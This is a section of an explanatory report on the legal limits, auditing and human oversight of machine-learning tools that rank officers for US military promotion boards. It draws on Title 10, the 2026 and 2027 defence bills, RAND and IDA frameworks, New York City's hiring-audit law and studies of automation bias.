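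Choosing the starting date would be hard. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, three years before GenAI.mil, so some reports from 2024 probably contain AI text. The Air Force also changed its evaluation forms in 2022, which would complicate any comparison there. The Marine Corps's labelling rule could help, if raters follow it for fitness reports. Showing the label to analysts but not to promotion boards would give raters less reason to hide their use of AI.

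The comparison would also need about 1,200 officers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.4 to 0.3. The Army's command assessment was large enough, but it ended in 2025, the same year GenAI.mil launched. The new Joint Warfighter Evaluation could provide results for colonels, but superiors wrote most of those colonels' reports before the tools existed.

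## Legal limits and tests before a ranking system is used

US law strictly limits what information an officer promotion board may see, but it does little to ensure that the information predicts who will do the next job well. A model could therefore comply with the law and still have the wrong target. Finding that fault requires testing, but the most common tests are designed to detect other problems.

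### What a promotion board may see

The U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the federal law on the armed forces, allows a promotion board four kinds of information about a particular officer:

- material from the officer's official file
- other "substantiated, relevant information" that the service secretary decides could materially affect the board's deliberations
- whatever the officer sends the board under the rules
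- a factual summary of the other three, which administrative staff prepare to help the board

All members must have access to this information, and it becomes part of the board's record. Since 2013 a Pentagon rule has also let boards consider "automated computer summaries" of an officer's official record, according to *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management*, a study by the research institute IDA (Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues, 2023).

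A program that lists an officer's postings, schools and top ratings clearly fits that rule. A learned score, such as 0.73, is harder to classify. Boards already see some calculated numbers, such as the Marine Corps's relative value, but anyone with the rater's reports can check that number with a fixed formula. A learned score also depends on how earlier boards decided the cases of thousands of other officers, so it is closer to a prediction than to a summary of one officer's file.

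If a score counts as "other information", the secretary must make it available to the officer and allow a reasonable opportunity to comment before a board sees it. The statute does not require this for a factual summary, so a service that called its score a summary could show it to a board without showing it to the officer.

The law also bars a service from passing one board's summary to the next unless it places the summary properly in the officer's file or supplies it again under the same rules. This offers only a little protection against a bad score that follows an officer for years, because a model given the same old reports will produce much the same score.

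### Why the Army wants authority from Congress

According to Task & Purpose and MeriTalk, Colonel Malejko said that the Army would need authority from Congress to extend its enlisted pilot to officer boards, but he did not name the law that prevented this.

The most likely legal obstacle is that the pilot screens people out before the board reads their files. For officer promotions, the secretary must give the board the name and pertinent records of every officer it is to consider. The board can recommend only officers whom a majority of its members find fully qualified and among the best qualified. Software that removed officers beforehand would make part of a decision that Congress gave to the board's members.

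These sections of the law don't cover enlisted promotions, which the services run under their own regulations. They also didn't apply to AutoCSL, because it selected people to invite to a command assessment, not to promote. Using software only to sort the files for an officer board would be a borderline case, because the members would still receive every file but might spend very little time on the ones at the bottom.

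The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 does not appear to grant the authority. The personnel draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800* has a section on "flexibility" for selection boards, but it would instead change who must sit on boards for certain Navy officers and let a secretary keep fully qualified officers on active duty without a board. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists the officer-policy headings in the Senate version, and none mentions AI or automated scoring. Another Senate heading calls for "racial neutrality, and exclusive use of merit" in personnel actions. Such a requirement could rule out separate cut-offs by race, but it wouldn't obviously conflict with an audit that only compares groups.

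The House draft would also have the Army pilot a digital record that follows soldiers from recruitment to discharge, with "decision-support tools to inform readiness and retention decisions". The Army would have to report within 180 days on any further authorities it needed, and could use that report to ask about promotion boards. It would also have to propose measures of user satisfaction, paperwork, retention and the move to civilian life. Congress could not tell from these measures whether the tools had improved any decision.

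The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). A Senate vote to take up that chamber's version had failed on July 14 (LegiScan, 2026, *US SB4784*). There is no sign that the bill has become law since then, and *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of a separate spending bill, still refers to it by its Senate number. The text could still change.

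### Secret deliberations and narrow appeals

Another section of Title 10 keeps promotion boards' proceedings secret. Nobody can use the members' discussions, or any record of them, in a lawsuit without the service secretary's consent. Secrecy lets members speak frankly about colleagues, but it makes a ranking system harder to audit. To learn whether members defer to a score, an auditor would need to know what they thought before and after seeing it. A service could study this with mock boards instead, as the Army did when it tested the effect of photographs.

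The law also protects board members who ignore a score. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials may not "censure, reprimand, or admonish" them for their recommendations. RAND has proposed using its model as a benchmark for human decisions. If the Air Force extended this proposal to promotion boards, it could investigate why a board departed from the benchmark, but it couldn't punish the members for doing so.

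An officer who is passed over can appeal in two main ways. The secretary can convene a special selection board if the original board broke the law, made a material error or lacked material information. The special board looks at the file as it should have appeared, alongside a sample of files from officers who were and were not selected. The officer can also apply to a correction board, a panel of civilians that can change a military record to fix an error or remove an injustice.

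Both routes work best for factual mistakes, such as a missing report. An officer with an unfairly low score would first have to learn that a score existed and then show that it was a material error. Proving the error would be hard if the model had worked as designed and given no credit for the rater's unusual wording. If a special board used the same model on the same file, it would get the same score, so its members should read the file without seeing a score.

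Individual appeals are also a slow way to fix an error that affects hundreds of files. A service that finds a fault in a model should rescore every affected file, as the Air Force re-marked every test after its scoring-key mistake. A section of the Senate bill would prohibit staff cuts at the agencies that review military records. This would help with ordinary appeals but would not require a service to rescore files.

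### Names removed after the board has voted

A board's recommendations can be changed after it reports them. The 2026 defence act requires notice to Congress when the President or the Secretary of Defense removes a name from a board's report "for any reason other than misconduct", according to the Congressional Research Service. The law does not require notice when officials only delay a promotion, but the Senate's 2027 bill would.

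Even a few removals can distort training labels. Suppose a board considers 1,000 majors and recommends 500, including 40 of the 80 from one small group. Officials then remove 20 names, 10 of them from that group.

| | Board recommended | Finally promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Small group (80 majors) | 40 (50.0%) | 30 (37.5%) |
| Everyone else (920 majors) | 460 (50.0%) | 450 (48.9%) |

Only 2% of the labels have changed, so a model trained on final promotions would have almost the same overall accuracy, but it would learn an 11-point gap that the board did not create.

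Delayed promotions cause a different error. If a developer copies the database during a delay, an officer whom the board selected looks the same as one it passed over. Officials normally have six months to resolve a delay, but they can extend it, and a criminal case can take much longer.

Developers can avoid both problems by storing the board's recommendation, any later removal and the promotion date in separate columns. They should also record the reason for each removal. Misconduct may be a good reason to change the label, because it is information about the officer that the board may not have had. A developer can learn nothing from an unexplained removal about how well the officer would have done the job.

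### The AI assessment duty in the 2026 defence act

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, including those for human resources. The requirement is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Pentagon had to set up a team by June 1, 2026, and the team must complete a standard assessment framework by June 1, 2027. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing, security and ethics. The assessments are due by January 1, 2028.

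Software counts as a major system only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, which could exclude the software with the most influence on careers. Project Compass, which emails job recommendations to sailors across the Navy, would probably qualify. A screening algorithm like AutoCSL might have a few dozen users among analysts, branch staff and board members, yet its scores affect thousands of officers. A threshold based on the number of people a system ranks would be better.

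The duty also excludes systems that the Pentagon uses only for research or testing. That exclusion is reasonable for software whose output affects nobody, but it would be a poor reason to exempt a pilot program that scores soldiers for an actual board.

The section does not by itself stop a service from using a system before it has been assessed, although the new team must design a process for approving uses. The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees on its progress but doesn't have to publish the results. A system could therefore pass an assessment and rank soldiers without those soldiers learning what the assessors had checked.

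### RAND's safety framework

RAND has proposed a simpler standard for the Air Force. Schulker and colleagues call a personnel model safe if it is accurate, fair and explainable. They advise the Air Force to publish acceptable limits on each criterion for different kinds of use. A tool that suggests training courses could have looser limits than one that ranks majors for promotion.

Setting and publishing the limits before testing matters because developers can easily talk themselves into accepting a result they already have. Suppose the published limit on the average scoring error for any branch is 0.1 points, and a test finds an error of 0.15. The developer then has to fix the model or publicly defend an exception, whereas without the limit the developer might decide that 0.15 is small enough.

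RAND's *Safe Use of Machine Learning for Air Force Human Resource Management* describes how researchers tried the framework on models they had built for officer promotion and education boards. Schulker and colleagues concluded from such case studies that machine learning is feasible for these boards, but a feasible model might not help a board choose better officers.

A model with the wrong target could also meet all three criteria. It could predict past boards accurately, treat every group equally by the chosen measure, and give a clear reason for each score, and still reward officers for qualities that don't matter in the next job. RAND partly guards against this by telling the Air Force to specify its objectives before it chooses a form of decision support. Specifying objectives deserves at least as much scrutiny as the three criteria.

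### IDA's questions for each stage of a project

IDA's framework starts earlier, by asking whether machine learning is the right tool at all. Gelder and colleagues set out questions for planning, choosing data, designing the model and putting it to use. Some of them would have exposed problems in the systems that the services have already built or tested:

- **Would another approach work better?** If a board mainly lacks time, more board members or a plain summary might help more than a score.
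- **Why did the organisation collect the data?** Raters wrote evaluation reports to persuade human boards, so the reports are partly advocacy.
- **Does any permitted item reveal something the board may not consider?** A list of past jobs can reveal an officer's sex even after developers delete that field.
- **Are there test cases with known answers?** The Army could have kept 50 strong military intelligence reports and required every new version of AutoCSL to score them highly. That might have caught the error that later forced it to add more than 30 officers back.
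- **Can developers replace one faulty part?** If a narrative score and a ratings score are separate, a service can switch off the first without losing the second.

Gelder and colleagues also present a fictional case in which a promotion board considers summary numbers produced by machine learning. They discuss the case using the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which require systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They don't reach a final conclusion on whether this use would be legal or ethical. But they suggest that a decision that would be unlawful without machine learning is presumably unlawful with it, and that adjusting scores to close gaps between groups may be legal only in limited circumstances.

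Their main standard is whether the new process would be at least as good as the present one. This is fair to the software, because human boards are also hurried and inconsistent. But no service knows how often its boards choose the wrong people, so a service that wants to make the comparison has to start measuring its boards as well as its model.

IDA recommends introducing such systems gradually and considering a standing body to oversee them. It also recommends documentation that ordinary users can understand, including what the model leaves out. For example, a board member who knows that a score excludes combat awards can look for them in the file.

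### What each test can find

No single test covers all the ways a ranking can go wrong.

| Test | A fault it can find | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human scores | The model copies reviewers badly | The reviewers were wrong |
| Comparison by group and branch | One group gets unexpectedly low scores | Errors in small groups, or errors spread across all groups |
| Altered records | A change of name or age changes the score | Other details in the file that give the same clue |
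| Shadow test | Missing data, or poor results on new files | Gaming and undue trust in the score |
| Later outcomes | Boards preferred the wrong officers | Good officers who never got the job |
| Overrides | Errors that staff notice | Errors in files that nobody reopens |
| Appeals | Factual mistakes in one officer's record | Errors that the officer can't see |

Developers usually start by measuring how often a model agrees with a board's decisions, because they already have the data. But the model that agrees most may not make the best decisions. Suppose a board is right about 80% of officers, and model A agrees with it 95% of the time and model B 85%. If every disagreement corrects a mistake by the board, A is right about 85% of officers and B about 95%. If every disagreement is a new mistake, A is right about 75% and B about 65%. Developers cannot tell from the board's decisions alone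 whether the disagreements are corrections or new mistakes.

Altered-record tests work well for names, as in the résumé studies, but less well for details tied to the rest of the career. If testers change an officer's branch from infantry to intelligence but leave the infantry training and command posts in place, the file will be unlike any in the model's training data. A strange score may then reflect this mismatch more than the branch itself.

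In a shadow test, the model scores current candidates while the board works without seeing the results. Developers should lock the scores away before the board votes so they can't adjust the model to match its decisions. Raters have little reason to write for a score that affects nobody, so the test can't show how they would respond if the score counted. But it provides a baseline for detecting gaming later. If the average narrative score is 4.2 in two years of shadow testing and 4.5 in the first year of real use, while training results and other independent measures haven't changed, raters have probably learned what raises the score.

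Only later outcomes can show that the boards themselves were wrong. That evidence could come from direct assessments like those in the Army's cancelled program, or from a five-year pilot that Congress ordered in December 2024. In the pilot, peers and subordinates assess lieutenant colonels, colonels and their Navy equivalents who are eligible for command. According to the U.S. Code, it covers fields such as Navy surface warfare, Marine infantry and Air Force operations, and officers may not influence who assesses them.

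This pilot could partly solve the problem of selective labels, because officers are assessed when they become eligible and not only after they get a command. The ratings would still describe leadership in the present job, not the next one. At the end of the pilot, each service must report whether the assessments improved selection. The services could learn much more by also checking how well the assessments predict performance in command.

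Overrides and appeals are more useful when a service records why each one succeeded. Repeated corrections for the same phrase point to a fault in the model, while corrections for unrelated reasons may reflect ordinary mistakes. If a phrase keeps causing errors, the service should search for it in the files of people who never complained.

### How large must a branch be for an audit to work?

When an auditor compares selection rates across branches, chance can hide a serious error in a small branch. Suppose a model normally selects 40% of candidates, but a fault cuts the rate to 20% in one branch. The auditor raises an alarm if the number selected there is so low that, at the normal rate, chance would produce it less than 5% of the time.

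| Candidates in the branch | Expected at 40% | Expected at 20% | Alarm if this many or fewer | Chance of detecting the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 38% |
| 20 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 41% |
| 40 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 84% |
| 80 | 32 | 16 | 24 | 99% |

With 20 candidates, the faulty model would select four on average. A model without the fault would select four or fewer about 5.1% of the time, which is just above the auditor's limit. The auditor would therefore miss the fault more often than not, even though the fault halves the branch's selections. A branch needs about 40 candidates for a good chance of detection.

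An auditor who checks 20 branches at a 5% limit could get about one false alarm by chance alone. Lowering the limit for each branch to 0.25% would largely prevent this, but the auditor would then need about 80 candidates per branch for a similar chance of detecting the fault. More candidates are also needed when selection is rarer. If the normal selection rate is 10% and the fault cuts it to 5%, the auditor needs about 200 candidates even at the 5% limit.

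Combining several years of results gives an auditor a better chance of detecting errors in how a model ranks candidates in small branches. A branch with 20 candidates a year has 100 over five years. But if the service retrains its model every year, those results come from five different models, and an error in the newest may be harder to detect when its results are combined with those of four better ones. The auditor should instead run the newest model on all five years of files, after confirming that the developers did not train it on them.

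An alarm does not show what caused it. The branch may have had weaker candidates, or past boards may have undervalued it. Experienced officers from the branch could help distinguish these explanations by reading a sample of the low-scoring files without seeing the scores. For a branch with only ten candidates, they could read every file, which would be more reliable than any statistical test.

### New York City's hiring audits

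Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit from the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tools.

The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and racial group, and divides it by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Auditors don't have to examine whether the tool finds good workers. They also don't have to examine age or disability, the subject of major claims in the Workday case.

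*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, because some may not use the tools it covers. Employers also decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough to fall under the law, so an outsider can't tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the rule.

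Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, reported that city officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

A military version of New York City's audit rule should therefore not let the office that runs a model decide whether the model needs an audit. It should also set a pass mark and compare career fields. New York's method compares men with women and one race with another, so it could easily have missed AutoCSL's error with military intelligence officers. The city also lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a pool of 2,000 officers, that could exclude a group of 39, which is almost large enough for an audit to detect a halved selection rate.

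Armed forces have an advantage over New York City because a single headquarters knows every model it uses on promotion files and can order tests on all of them, whereas the city has to find the tools first.

### Do human reviewers correct a ranking?

The services usually answer doubts about a model by saying that people make the final decision. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. In the hiring experiment with a simulated biased AI, people followed strongly biased advice in up to 90% of cases.

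Reviewers can become less accurate when the model they check is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés, some with the help of AI. Recruiters given a high-quality AI judged the applications less accurately than those given a lower-quality one, apparently because they put in less effort. If AutoCSL's successors make fewer visible mistakes, board members may check their output less carefully and miss more of the errors that remain.

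People can be better at rejecting wrong scores under the right conditions. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania who used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations.

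The hotline staff had advantages that a promotion board may lack. They handled every call, whatever its score, and they knew what the caller had said, which the score did not take into account. Board members mostly read the same reports as the model, though a branch representative who knows how intelligence officers write is closer to the hotline staff's position.

Reviewers who see only a shortlist are the least able to correct a model's mistakes. Suppose a model reduces 1,000 candidates to 400, leaving out 30 who deserved a place and including 30 who did not. A perfect board could reject the 30 weak officers on the shortlist, but it could not restore the 30 good ones because it never saw their files. Giving the board more training, more time or a better explanation of the scores would not help those officers.

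The service could also mix 40 randomly chosen rejected files into the 400 without marking them. At five minutes a file, this would add about three hours and 20 minutes to each board member's work. If the board selected several of the 40, the service should have people read the other 560 rejected files.

The service can also test in advance whether members defer to the model's scores. In a rehearsal, it could give members 50 old files, five of them with deliberately wrong scores, and count how many of the five they corrected. If they usually caught only one, the service could not rely on human review to catch the model's mistakes. It could then try having members score each file before seeing the model's score, and run the rehearsal again.
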